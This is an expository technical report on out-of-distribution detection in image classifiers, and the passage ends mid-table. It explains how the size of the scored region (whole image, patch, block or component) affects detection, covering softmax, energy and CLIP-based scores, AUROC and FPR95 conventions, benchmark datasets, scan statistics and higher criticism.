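# Whole image, patch or part: how the size of the region scored affects out-of-distribution detection in image classifiers

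## What does an out-of-distribution detector measure, and at what scale?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of deciding whether an image is too unlike a classifier's training data for the classifier's answer to be reliable. An image classifier assigns every image to one of a fixed list of classes, even when the image shows something that isn't on the list. Suppose the list includes "basket" but not "bucket", and the classifier receives a photograph of a bucket. The bucket has the outline, open top and arched handle of a basket, and differs from the baskets in the training set mainly in the texture of its body, which is smooth rather than woven. The classifier answers "basket", possibly with high confidence, and a detector should flag the image. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses this pair as its example of a difference that a detector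 working from the whole image overlooks.

An image is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the kind of data and the set of classes that the classifier's designers had in mind. Otherwise it is out-of-distribution (OOD). Most benchmarks decide this by class. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) counts an image as OOD only if it contains no object from any known class, even in the background. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) adopts the convention that the known classes are those on the task's list, whatever else the network saw in training. For example, CLIP learned from 400 million image–caption pairs to place an image and its caption near each other in one vector space. Its training images very probably included many buckets, but a bucket is still OOD if the task lists only baskets.

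A detector gives each image $x$ a score $S(x)$, which is higher for images that look more like ID data, and accepts the image if the score reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Researchers usually set $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID images pass, which requires no OOD examples. The detector can still reject an ID image, such as a basket (a false alarm), or accept an OOD image, such as a bucket (a miss).

### From pixels to one vector

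Most of the detectors discussed here run on a vision transformer, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). The network cuts the image into a grid of square patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels with patches $P$ pixels wide gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. CLIP ViT-B/16, the version of CLIP that much of this research uses, has this grid. A linear map turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the network adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position.

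The network adds one more vector to these 196, the class token, which belongs to no patch. All 197 then go through a stack of layers (12 in the base model). In each layer, self-attention updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others. By the end, each patch vector also carries some information from elsewhere in the image, and the class token carries information from all of it. The final class token serves as the image's embedding, the vector that represents the image. CLIP then uses a linear map to project this embedding into the space it shares with text, as *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) describes.

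Other networks have no class token and pool instead: they combine the vectors of all regions into one. Plain average pooling gives each region the same weight. The convolutional version of CLIP learns the weights, and Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *GL-MCM*, write the operation out. Leaving aside the final map into text space, it is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \sum_i a_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad \sum_i a_i = 1,$$

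where $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a vector computed from region $i$ and the weight $a_i$ is larger the better that region matches a query computed from the average of all regions. With either design, many local descriptions go in (196 of them in ViT-B/16) and one vector comes out.

A classifier compares that vector with each class and produces one raw number per class, called a logit. A global score is a detection score computed from this single embedding or its logits. The network also contains the patch vectors, and a detector can score them one at a time to give patch scores. Foreground regions, blocks of patches and components (parts such as a handle) fall between the whole image and a single patch in size. Granularity is the size of the region over which a detector combines evidence before judging it. It matters because a change confined to a few patches has little effect on an average over all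 196.

### Three global scores

The oldest of the three in common use is the maximum softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ among $K$ classes. The softmax function turns logits into positive numbers that sum to one, and the score is the largest of them:

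$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

A classifier's confidence is a poor estimate of the probability that it is right, but it can still be used to detect out-of-distribution images, because a detector only needs familiar images to score higher than unfamiliar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Even so, a real digit scored higher than a noise image in 90% of random pairs.

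The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, keeps information that softmax discards. Its form is

$$-E(x) = T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T},$$

where the temperature $T$ is usually 1. Take two images with logits (10, 2, 1) and (5, −3, −4). Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, and the gaps are equal, so both images score 0.9995. The negative energies are about 10 and 5. In a real pair from the paper, a CIFAR-10 image (small photographs in ten classes) and an OOD photograph of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The formula remains a standard ingredient: *TriScore* (2026) uses it after subtracting each class's average logit on ID data, since some classes receive large logits whatever the picture.

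CLIP needs no classifier trained on the task. Its text encoder turns a phrase such as "this is a photo of a basket" into a vector, and $s_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between that vector and the image embedding. Maximum concept matching (MCM), the score of Ming and colleagues, is then

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

Ming and colleagues set the temperature $\tau$ to 1, which makes the scores look oddly close together. If one class name out of 1,000 has a similarity of 0.30 to the image and the other 999 have 0.20, the score is 0.00111. If all match equally, it is 0.00100. As before, only the order of the scores matters. They argue that softmax, which can hurt detection in ordinary classifiers, helps here because an OOD image tends to have nearly the same similarity to every class name, and softmax brings out the contrast with an ID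 image that has one clear match.

Distance-based scores, a different family, measure how far an image's embedding lies from the embeddings of training images. The Mahalanobis distance, for instance, gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary a lot. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that the best family of scores changed with the network and with the severity of the shift. So if a method changes both its formula and its region size, any gain may come from the formula.

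### What AUROC and FPR95 count

Nearly every experiment uses two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image receives a more ID-like score than a random OOD image, so a detector that guesses at random gets 50%. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts as ID when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images, and lower is better.

The same detector can look excellent by AUROC and fairly poor by FPR95. Suppose it scores 20 in-distribution images of baskets and 5 out-of-distribution images of buckets. Eighteen baskets score above 0.60, one scores 0.52 and one 0.30. The buckets score 0.58, 0.55, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. AUROC is the share of the 100 basket–bucket pairs in which the basket scores higher. That is true of all 90 pairs with the eighteen high-scoring baskets, three with the basket at 0.52 and one with the basket at 0.30, so AUROC is 94%.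 For FPR95, the threshold must accept 19 of the 20 baskets, which puts it at 0.52. Two of the five buckets also pass, so FPR95 is 40%.

The name "false positive rate" is misleading here because "positive" means ID, so a false positive is a miss, an OOD image that the detector accepts. FPR95 measures the rate of misses when false alarms on ID images are held at 5%. If a detector gives low scores to baskets (ID) with odd shadows, the threshold is lowered until 95% of baskets pass. The false alarm rate therefore stays at 5%, but the detector accepts more buckets (OOD), which raises FPR95.

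Some papers reverse the convention. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, defines OOD as the positive class. Read literally, FPR95 then means the share of ID images rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. In the example, catching all five buckets means wrongly rejecting two baskets, so FPR95 falls from 40% to 10% even though the detector is the same. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) points out that papers using one convention cite results from papers using the other without explanation. AUROC is the same under both conventions. In the rest of this report, FPR95 always means the share of OOD images accepted.

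### Which differences should a detector reject?

Researchers separate semantic shift, where the class is new, from covariate shift, where the appearance changes but the class does not. For a classifier whose training images show baskets in daylight and no buckets, a photograph of a bucket is a semantic shift and a photograph of a basket at night is a covariate shift.

Within semantic shift, far-OOD images are clearly unlike the known classes (a page of digits shown to an animal classifier), while near-OOD images resemble them. Papers draw the boundary differently. *OpenOOD* (2022) used "near" for test sets with only a semantic shift and "far" for sets that also change in style. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues instead sort test sets by how difficult they are for detectors, and Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier sort by distance between CLIP embeddings. None of these definitions considers how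 much of the image differs from the training data, so a near-OOD result is not by itself evidence about small regions. Fine-grained OOD is closer to a test of small regions, because the unknown class differs from a known one only in details, like a bird species with a different wing. In compositional OOD, each part is familiar but the arrangement is not, as with a cup whose handle is inside it.

A user would normally want the detector to reject all unknown classes, whether far, near or fine-grained, because any label the classifier could give them would be wrong. The same applies to most compositional cases, though a cup with a misplaced handle is arguably still a cup.

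Researchers disagree about whether covariate-shifted images should count as OOD. *COOkeD* (2025) treats them as ID because the classifier should be able to handle them, and Zhang and colleagues likewise hold that a blurry photograph of a dog still belongs to the dog class. When they added covariate-shifted images to the ID side of the test, every current approach struggled. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view for medical images in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions without ink marks or colour charts and counted photographs with them as OOD. The marks don't change the lesion, but they make the classifier less accurate, which a doctor would want to know.

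Both positions seem reasonable, and which one fits depends on whether the classifier still gets the picture right and how much harm a wrong answer would do. The choice affects how a region-sensitive detector is judged, because reacting to a patch of ink counts as a success under Anthony and colleagues' rule and as a false alarm under the other. Size also affects detection. Anthony and colleagues left out charts covering 10% or more of the image because detectors found those easily whatever their colour. Among the smaller marks, colour made a large difference. The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC on red ink, which resembles the lesions, than on black.

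### The main test sets

The usual benchmark treats ImageNet-1K as in-distribution and four collections that Huang and Li (2021) assembled in *MOS* as out-of-distribution. Other datasets test narrower abilities.

| Test set | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 classes, mostly objects and animals | ID |
| iNaturalist | 10,000 photographs from 110 plant classes | OOD |
| SUN | 10,000 images of 50 nature-related scenes, such as forests and icebergs | OOD |
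| Places | 10,000 images from 50 scene categories | OOD |
| Textures | 5,640 images of surface patterns | OOD |
| NINCO | 5,879 hand-checked photographs in 64 classes | Near-OOD |
| CUB | Photographs of bird species, some known and some held out | Fine-grained OOD |
| ObjectNet | Familiar objects in unusual views; 104 classes shared with ImageNet | ID under covariate shift |

Some images in the older out-of-distribution test sets contain objects from ImageNet classes. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several sets and found such objects in 59.5% of those from Places, 25.6% from Textures and 2.5% from iNaturalist. For example, Places includes "hayfield" as a scene, although "hay" is an ImageNet class, and some striped textures are zebras. A detector is penalised for correctly recognising a small known object in the background, and close attention to local regions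 could make this more likely. Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO to remove the problem, checking every image by eye.

Some datasets are much harder than others. Liu, Chang and colleagues ran MCM on CLIP ViT-B/16 and measured an average FPR95 of 37.6% with ImageNet as ID and 73.0% on the birds, where they treated half the species in each family-like group as known. Some of that gap may come from CLIP representing bird names less well than the names of household objects, rather than from the small differences between species.

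Users want a detector to flag small changes that alter what the object is and to accept ordinary variation of any size. A photo of a basket taken from above in a dark kitchen may differ from the training images in nearly all of its 196 patches, but the detector should still accept it. It should also accept a stretcher with people standing around it, which Miyai and colleagues observe is how most of ImageNet's stretchers appear. It should flag a bucket even if the image matches one of a training basket everywhere except where the weave should be.

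## How does region size trade misses against false alarms?

Suppose an image matches the training images everywhere except in four of its 196 patches. Whether a detector catches it depends on how the detector combines the 196 patch scores. To illustrate this, the detection rates below are calculated for an idealised image rather than measured on a real detector.

In the example, each of the 196 patches has an anomaly score, which is higher for patches that look less like ID data (the opposite of $S(x)$ in the previous section). On ID images, the scores are independent draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The anomaly raises the scores of four patches in a 2 × 2 square by 2 standard deviations. The detector combines the scores into one number and rejects the image if that number exceeds a threshold that 5% of ID images also exceed.

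### A small, strong anomaly

Averaging over the whole image ranks images in the same order as summing their patch scores. The sum of 196 independent scores has a standard deviation of √196 = 14, and the anomaly adds 4 × 2 = 8, or 8/14 = 0.57 standard deviations. A false alarm rate of 5% puts the threshold at 1.645 standard deviations, so the average detects the anomaly only when noise adds at least the other 1.07. This happens about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for rejecting images at random. The 192 unaffected patches dilute the anomaly because they add noise but no evidence.

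Taking the highest patch score avoids dilution, but any of the 196 patches can cause a false alarm by chance. On an ID image, about ten patches exceed 1.645. To hold false alarms at 5% per image, the probability that each patch exceeds the threshold must be only $1 - 0.95^{1/196} \approx 0.00026$, so the threshold must be 3.47. An affected patch exceeds it 7% of the time. With four such patches, and a small chance that some other patch exceeds it, the detection rate is about 29%.

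We can instead divide the 14 × 14 grid into 49 blocks of 2 × 2 patches, average the scores in each block and take the highest average. The average of four scores has a standard deviation of ½, so an anomaly that fills one block and raises each of its scores by 2 raises the block's average by 4 standard deviations. The threshold is also lower, at 3.08 standard deviations, because there are only 49 chances of a false alarm. The detection rate is about 83%.

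That figure holds only if the anomaly fits the block exactly. If the anomaly is shifted one patch to the side, it is split evenly between two blocks and the rate drops to about 30%. If it is also shifted one patch down, four blocks contain one affected patch each and the rate is about 12%, slightly worse than averaging the whole image.

All these cases follow one rule. If a region has $m$ patches, and the anomaly raises $j$ of them by $\mu$, the region's average rises by

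$$\frac{j\,\mu}{\sqrt{m}}$$

standard deviations. Chan and Walther (2011), in *Detection with the scan and the average likelihood ratio*, use the same relation for stretches of a data series. The rise is greatest when the region covers the whole anomaly and nothing else.

Sliding the 2 × 2 window one patch at a time reduces the alignment problem and gives 169 overlapping positions. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% false-alarm rate equally among the positions, raises the threshold to 3.44. The detection rate is then at least 71% wherever the square lies. Not knowing the anomaly's position lowers the detection rate fairly little here, provided the window is the right size.

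### A weak anomaly over half the image

No region size is best for every shift, because the ranking changes if the anomaly raises 98 patches by only 0.5. The sum then rises by 49, or 3.5 standard deviations, and the whole-image average detects about 97% of such images. Blocks of four detect about 39%. The highest patch detects about 16%, because a patch raised by 0.5 still has only a 0.15% chance of passing the threshold of 3.47. Each patch holds so little evidence that a detector has to add up many patches.

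### What if patches share errors or have heavy tails?

Lighting and style can shift all of an image's patch scores together. Suppose each image has its own random offset, shared by all its patches, with a variance of 0.1. Averaging reduces the independent noise but not the offset, so the variance of the whole-image average rises from 1/196, or about 0.005, to 0.105. The small anomaly raises that average by only 0.04, while the standard deviation is now 0.32. The table shows each detection rate without the offset, followed by an arrow and the rate with it. The false alarm rate is 5% throughout.

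| Score | 4 patches raised by 2 | 98 patches raised by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the whole image | 14% → 6% | 97% → 19% |
| Highest of 49 aligned blocks | 83% → 65% | 39% → 23% |
| Highest patch | 29% → 25% | 16% → 14% |

The offset worsens detection more for larger regions. With the offset, the whole-image average is no longer the best score even for detecting the broad anomaly, because the anomaly raises that average by only 0.25, less than an ordinary change of lighting does in this example.

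An offset that is identical across patches is easy to remove (*Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise*, 2009). A detector can subtract the image's average score from every patch, which returns the highest-patch and block scores almost to their original rates on the small anomaly. But the subtraction also removes any image-wide anomaly, because every image then averages zero. Real patch errors are usually only partly shared across patches, for reasons a later section explains.

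The highest patch has a different weakness, because its threshold depends on the most extreme scores that ID images produce. These are very rare under a normal distribution. If the scores instead follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance, the heavier tails raise the highest-patch threshold from 3.47 to about 6.1, and its detection rate on the small anomaly falls from 29% to under 6%. The detection rate of the whole-image average stays near 14%, because an average of 196 independent scores is close to normal in both cases.

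Rare but harmless content has a similar effect. Suppose one ID image in ten contains a price sticker that raises one patch's score by 5. Half of those images, or 5% of all ID images, then have a patch scoring above 5, which uses up the entire 5% allowance for false alarms. The threshold has to rise to about 5, and the detection rate is again under 6%.

Industrial inspection detectors, which look for defects in manufactured products, usually score an image by its highest patch score. *Tailored Transformation Invariance for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) uses this method because it tends to work well in experiments, but notes that it discards the size and number of the anomalous areas. *StructCore* (2026) criticizes it for keeping one extreme response and ignoring how the evidence is spread over the image. The difference between this method and averaging several high scores can be tiny.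 On MVTec AD, a standard set of product photographs, *Hyper-FSAD* (2026) reported an AUROC of 96.3% for the highest patch and 96.5% for the average of the top 1% of patches, with one normal image as reference. Averaging a fixed ten patches did worse, probably because the number of informative patches varies with the size of the defect. The highest patch score may also work unusually well on product photographs because they contain few unexpected features other than the defects.

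### Counting moderately high scores

A detector can also count the patches that score fairly high, which is a compromise between averaging all the patches and relying on one. On ID images in the example, about 10 of the 196 patches score above 1.645. Raising the scores of 98 patches by 0.5 increases that count to about 17, which is unusually high for an ID image even if none of the 17 scores is unusual on its own.

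The statistician John Tukey called this kind of reasoning "higher criticism". His class notes from 1976 tell of a young psychologist who runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce 12.5. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed the idea into a test that tries many significance levels $\alpha$ and keeps the most surprising count:

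$$\mathrm{HC} = \max_{0<\alpha\le\alpha_0} \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\big[(\text{fraction significant at } \alpha) - \alpha\big]}{\sqrt{\alpha(1-\alpha)}}.$$

They studied $n$ independent normal scores, of which about $n^{1-\beta}$ have a mean of $\sqrt{2r\log n}$ instead of 0. A larger $\beta$ means fewer raised scores, and a larger $r$ means a stronger shift. As $n$ grows, detection becomes certain or impossible depending on whether $r$ lies above or below the boundary

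$$\rho^*(\beta) = \begin{cases} \beta - \tfrac12, & \tfrac12 < \beta \le \tfrac34,\\ \left(1-\sqrt{1-\beta}\right)^2, & \tfrac34 < \beta < 1.\end{cases}$$

Higher criticism succeeds everywhere above this boundary, without advance knowledge of how many scores the anomaly raises or by how much. The highest score does equally well only when $\beta$ is at least ¾, meaning the anomaly raises at most about $n^{1/4}$ scores. When the anomaly raises more scores than that and the shift is weak, the best evidence lies among scores about twice as large as the shift, because raised scores reach that level far more often than ordinary ones, though still seldom.

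Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, show that when more than about $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ scores are raised, a test that adds up the squares of all the scores is essentially optimal. For 196 patches, $n^{1/4}$ is about 4 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 14. Read loosely, the theory suggests using the highest patch score for anomalies of up to four scattered patches, a count of high-scoring patches for four to fourteen, and a sum over the whole image for more than fourteen.

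These results are only a loose guide, because they describe what happens as $n$ grows without limit. Raising four patches by 2 corresponds to $r = 0.38$, well above the boundary of 0.24, but using the highest patch score detects only 29% of such images. Donoho and Jin used a million scores in their own simulation, and they warn that the sample needed close to the boundary can be enormous.

Donoho and Jin's results for heavy tails may be more useful for images. When the noise has tails at least as heavy as those of the double exponential distribution, higher criticism still reaches the best possible boundary, while the highest score falls short of it at every $\beta$ between ½ and 1. They note that wavelet coefficients of natural scenes, which measure local contrast at a given scale, have tails of this kind. They also recommend leaving out significance levels below $1/n$ in moderate-sized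 samples, because otherwise the most extreme score can dominate the statistic.

Shared errors remain a problem when counting patches above a threshold, because one offset can push dozens of them over it together. According to *Properties of higher criticism under strong dependence* (2008), the higher criticism statistic can behave very differently when the scores are strongly dependent, and detectors based on differences between scores may then do better.

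*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning* (2021) applies a related method to OOD detection. It compares each unit in a skin-disease classifier with its usual activity on ID images, then searches each layer for the group of units whose activity is jointly most unusual. Because the search is over network units, the group need not correspond to any one area of the picture. Higher criticism does not use position either. Shuffling the 196 patches would leave its value unchanged, although four high scores in a square are better evidence of a foreign object than four scattered ones.

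### Searching over place and size

Scan statistics make use of position. They compute a standardised sum for every candidate region $K$ and keep the highest,

$$\max_{K} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|K|}} \sum_{v \in K} X_v,$$

where $X_v$ is the score of patch $v$ and $|K|$ is the number of patches in the region. The sliding 2 × 2 window is a scan with one size. Epidemiologists use scans of many sizes to look for disease outbreaks.

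Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand (2010) showed in *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network* that, for a scan to find an anomaly in a compact region $K$ among $m$ locations, the region's standardised sum must rise by about $\sqrt{2\log(m/|K|)}$, again in the limit of large $m$. This is 3.2 for one patch out of 196 and 2.8 for four. Almost all of this requirement comes from not knowing where the region is. Searching over discs, ellipses and moderately elongated rectangles instead of discs alone raises it very little. Thin, curved regions need a larger rise because a narrow band can bend in so many ways, and the required rise grows as the band gets thinner. A basket's handle would therefore be harder to find by this kind of search than a square of missing weave with the same number of patches.

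A scan that applies one threshold to all sizes is biased towards small regions. The grid has 196 single patches but only four non-overlapping 7 × 7 windows, so the highest score on an ID image usually comes from a very small region. A threshold high enough to limit false alarms from small regions is needlessly strict for large ones. Chan and Walther measured the resulting loss of detections on a series of 10,000 points, using signals whose standardised sum was always 4, as for the 2 × 2 square above. The plain scan detected 38% of signals that covered 1% of the series and 39% of those that covered half of it. A modified scan, which subtracts a larger penalty from the scores of smaller windows, detected 37% and 89% respectively.

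Walther (2010), in *Optimal and fast detection of spatial clusters with scan statistics*, applied the same principle to rectangles in two dimensions by grouping them by size and giving each group its own threshold. Walther proved that, with enough data, this scan detects clusters essentially as well as a test given the right size in advance.

The choice of penalty matters more with limited data. In *Calibrating the scan statistic*, Walther and Perry (2020) calculated that for 1,000 points the penalty raises the threshold for a single point from 4.14 to 5.09. They also showed that the limiting theory is a coarse way to compare thresholds, because a plain scan that detects very short signals perfectly in the limit would still do so if its threshold were 100 higher. Their remedies detect small regions better but lose a little power for the very largest ones. One remedy scans only a sparse selection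 of windows and divides the false alarm allowance among them.

A simple version of that remedy works well in the example. The detector computes the whole-image average, the highest score among the 169 sliding 2 × 2 windows and the highest patch score, and gives each a third of the 5% false-alarm allowance. It then finds at least 61% of the small anomalies and at least 91% of the broad ones. A detector set to the right size in advance would find at least 71% and 97%. Covering several sizes therefore lowers these minimum rates by 10 and 6 points, far less than choosing the wrong size does.

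Those rates still assume independent, normal noise. Köhne and Mies (2025), in *At the edge of Donsker's Theorem*, proved that even slightly heavier tails can invalidate the standard penalty, because the penalised score grows without limit on data that contain no signal. Dividing each window's score by a factor that depends on its size, instead of subtracting a penalty, fixes this for a broad class of noise. Instead of using a formula, a detector's designers can also set the threshold for each size on held-out ID images. That keeps false alarms at the intended rate even with heavy tails or shared offsets, but it can't recover the detections lost to such noise.

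## Why does an embedding of the whole image lose small changes?

Averaging dilutes a small change, but that is only one reason a whole-image detector can miss a bucket that differs from a basket only in having a smooth side. The network may never have learned a feature that distinguishes smooth surfaces from woven ones. It may have such a feature in its patch vectors but lose it when it pools them. Or the embedding may retain the difference, but the score may not depend on it.

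The remedy depends on where the detail is lost. If it is lost in pooling, scoring smaller regions can recover it. If the network never encodes it, smaller regions won't help, and the network needs different training. If the detail is in the embedding but doesn't affect the score, a new scoring formula on the same embedding may be enough.

### Pooling with learned weights

With attention pooling, a change in one region's vector moves the embedding in proportion to that region's learned weight, if the weights stay the same.

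Suppose an image has 196 regions, and attention pooling puts 90% of the weight on the 40 regions that show a basket and the other 10% on the remaining 156. Four changed regions on the basket then have a combined weight of 9%, while four in the background have 0.26%. Plain averaging would give any four regions 2%. Attention pooling can make a small change easier or much harder to detect, depending on where it is.

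CLIP learned these weights before anyone chose a list of ID classes, so an image gets the same weights whatever the list contains. In a photograph of a stretcher surrounded by people, most of the weight may go to the people, even though the stretcher makes the image ID. An unknown object in a corner may get little weight for the same reason. Changing part of an image can also alter that part's weight. If the new content matches the pooling query less well than the old content did, the weight falls and the change has even less effect on the embedding.

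In a vision transformer, the weighted mixing happens in every layer, so no single set of weights shows how much each patch contributed to the class token.

### Details that training does not reward

Garrepalli (2022) points out in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* that a classifier with $K$ classes needs only about $\log_2 K$ bits to identify the right one. That is about 10 bits for 1,000 classes. In principle, training could remove all other information from the embedding.

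Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a convolutional network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, and the dogs' embeddings largely overlapped the cats'. Using the Mahalanobis distance to detect the dogs gave an AUROC of 53.7%, close to chance.

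Larger networks encode more information in their embeddings. To estimate the best result that any score could get from an embedding, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from labelled ID and OOD examples. Even with a very large vision transformer trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below 100% on a difficult set of classes from outside ImageNet-1K. They call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can miss information that the embedding encodes nonlinearly.

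Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, prove a stricter version of the argument. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the training task depends only on $x_1$. If the network compresses the image as far as the task allows, its embedding $z$ satisfies

$$I(x_2; z) = 0,$$

meaning that $z$ contains no information about $x_2$. No score computed from $z$ can then detect an unknown class that differs only in $x_2$. Yang and colleagues apply the theorem to networks that learn without labels, though this step of the proof would work equally well for a classifier whose classes depend only on $x_1$. Its weak point is the assumption of perfect compression, which real networks don't achieve.

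One test of this idea used photographs of faces with seven expressions and held out about a quarter of the expressions as OOD. The same face could then be ID with one expression and OOD with another, with the difference mainly around the mouth and eyebrows. A network trained without labels, by matching altered copies of the same photograph, reached an AUROC of only 52% to 55%. In one example, a heatmap showed that its embedding depended little on the mouth or eyebrows. A classifier trained with labels on the ID expressions reached an AUROC of 70.8% using its maximum softmax probability, but its FPR95 was still 88.2%.

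### Do detectors respond to novelty or to missing familiarity?

Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that detectors based on logits succeed mainly because unknown objects lack familiar features, and only to a small extent because they have new ones. The logit of class $k$ is a weighted sum,

$$f_k = \sum_j w_{kj} z_j,$$

where $z_j$ is feature $j$ of the embedding and $w_{kj}$ is its weight for that class. Many features are positive when a pattern is present and zero when it is absent. Suppose the outline, opening, handle and weave of a basket add 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the "basket" logit. A basket scores 10 and a smooth bucket scores 9. A basket seen from an awkward angle might score 8, so no threshold can reject the bucket and accept that basket. The bucket's smooth metal lowers the score further only if the network has a feature for it with a negative weight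 for "basket".

To test this, Dietterich and Guyer trained a classifier on eight kinds of object. They then blurred the object in each test photograph, leaving its outline and the background intact, to find which features depended on the object. Next, they measured how much each group of features lowered the highest logit on 857 photographs of unknown objects. In the photograph with the strongest novelty score, the loss of familiar features lowered the logit by 6.2. Features that normally indicate that something is absent lowered it by another 1.1, and all other features lowered it by about 0.2. Across all 857 photographs, familiar features accounted for nearly all the variation in the score.

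If the hypothesis is right, hiding part of a known object should also cause false alarms. AUROC fell from 67.1% to 54.0% when the known objects were blurred, but blurring a whole object is a far bigger change than altering one part, so the experiment doesn't show how small a loss can affect the score.

Another prediction was that training on more classes would help, because the network would learn more features. With ten known and ten unknown classes, adding 80 other classes to training raised AUROC from 75.7% to 88.6%, although the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. This fits the idea that the network misses some details because its original training didn't require them.

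Dietterich and Guyer predict, but didn't test, that a detector will miss a new object if the photograph also contains a familiar one. The familiar object still activates its usual features, so the score stays high. This matters for small changes because a small addition to an image often takes nothing familiar away. Dietterich and Guyer suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately. Unknown classes that closely resemble known ones cause a related problem, because they activate most of the familiar features. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap".

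In skin photographs, ink marks that resembled the lesions were easier to detect than those that didn't, which seems at first to contradict the hypothesis. Anthony and colleagues named this effect after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. However, the detectors that clearly did worse on dissimilar colours use the embedding's features rather than logits. This may be because the classifier has many features for the colours of lesions and few for black, so red ink changes the embedding more than black ink does. If so, black ink is hard to detect mostly because the embedding encodes it poorly.

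### What a list of class names leaves out

CLIP-based scores add another restriction, because they compare the embedding only with the names of the ID classes. Take MCM with a temperature of 1 and similarities that differ by no more than about 0.1. Its logarithm is then very nearly

$$\log S_{\text{MCM}} \approx s_{\max} - \bar{s} - \log K,$$

where $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity and $\bar{s}$ is the average over all $K$ names. If a detail moves the embedding by a small vector $\delta$, without changing which name is closest, the right-hand side changes by about

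$$\delta \cdot (\mathbf{t}_{\max} - \bar{\mathbf{t}}),$$

where $\mathbf{t}_{\max}$ is the text vector of the closest name and $\bar{\mathbf{t}}$ is the average text vector. CLIP ViT-B/16 has 512 dimensions in its shared space, but for small changes the score depends on only one direction. The difference between woven and smooth surfaces counts only as far as the vector for "basket" differs from the average name in that respect.

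How much this matters depends on the captions CLIP learned from. Yang and colleagues tested CLIPN, a version of CLIP adapted for OOD detection, on the expressions and two other sets of closely related classes, using three scoring rules. The table compares its AUROC with that of a classifier trained on the ID classes.

| Classes | CLIPN, range over three scores | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
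| Facial expressions | 44–59% | 71% |
| Car models | 65–81% | 69% |
| Dishes of food | 71–85% | 79% |

Captions in CLIPN's training data often include the make and model of a car, but the word "angry" may appear with a picture of a fist. The two systems also differ in network and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, but it does show that CLIP can pick up fine visual differences when captions describe them.

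Class-based scores can also reject an image because it matches too many classes. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several ID classes, which makes the classifier less certain of any one label. When Li and colleagues restricted the ID set to such photographs, AUROC against unknown classes was only about 60%.

### Experiments that change only part of the image

A clean way to test local sensitivity is to add something to an image and leave the rest unchanged. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) did this with chest X-rays in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*. They trained a convolutional network to tell enlarged hearts from collapsed lungs, then pasted a grey square covering 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the image at a random position on held-out images. They computed the Mahalanobis distance after every operation in the network.

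Larger squares were easier to detect, and detection was better in earlier layers than in the last hidden layer, where most studies compute the distance. Even the smallest square would cover about ten of 196 patches, so the experiment provides little evidence about changes the size of one or two patches.

Averaging alone can't explain why the last layer does worse, because Anthony and Kamnitsas averaged every layer's features over all positions before computing the distance, and the earlier layers still did better. A likelier explanation is that the later features are more specialised for the diagnosis.

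Their tests on real differences support the same conclusion. In one, they trained networks on X-rays without medical devices to detect fluid around the lungs, then counted X-rays with pacemakers as OOD. In the other, they trained on men's X-rays and counted women's as OOD. The table gives AUROC for two convolutional networks.

| Network and OOD images | Last hidden layer | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
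| ResNet-18, pacemakers | 57.1% | 75.1% |
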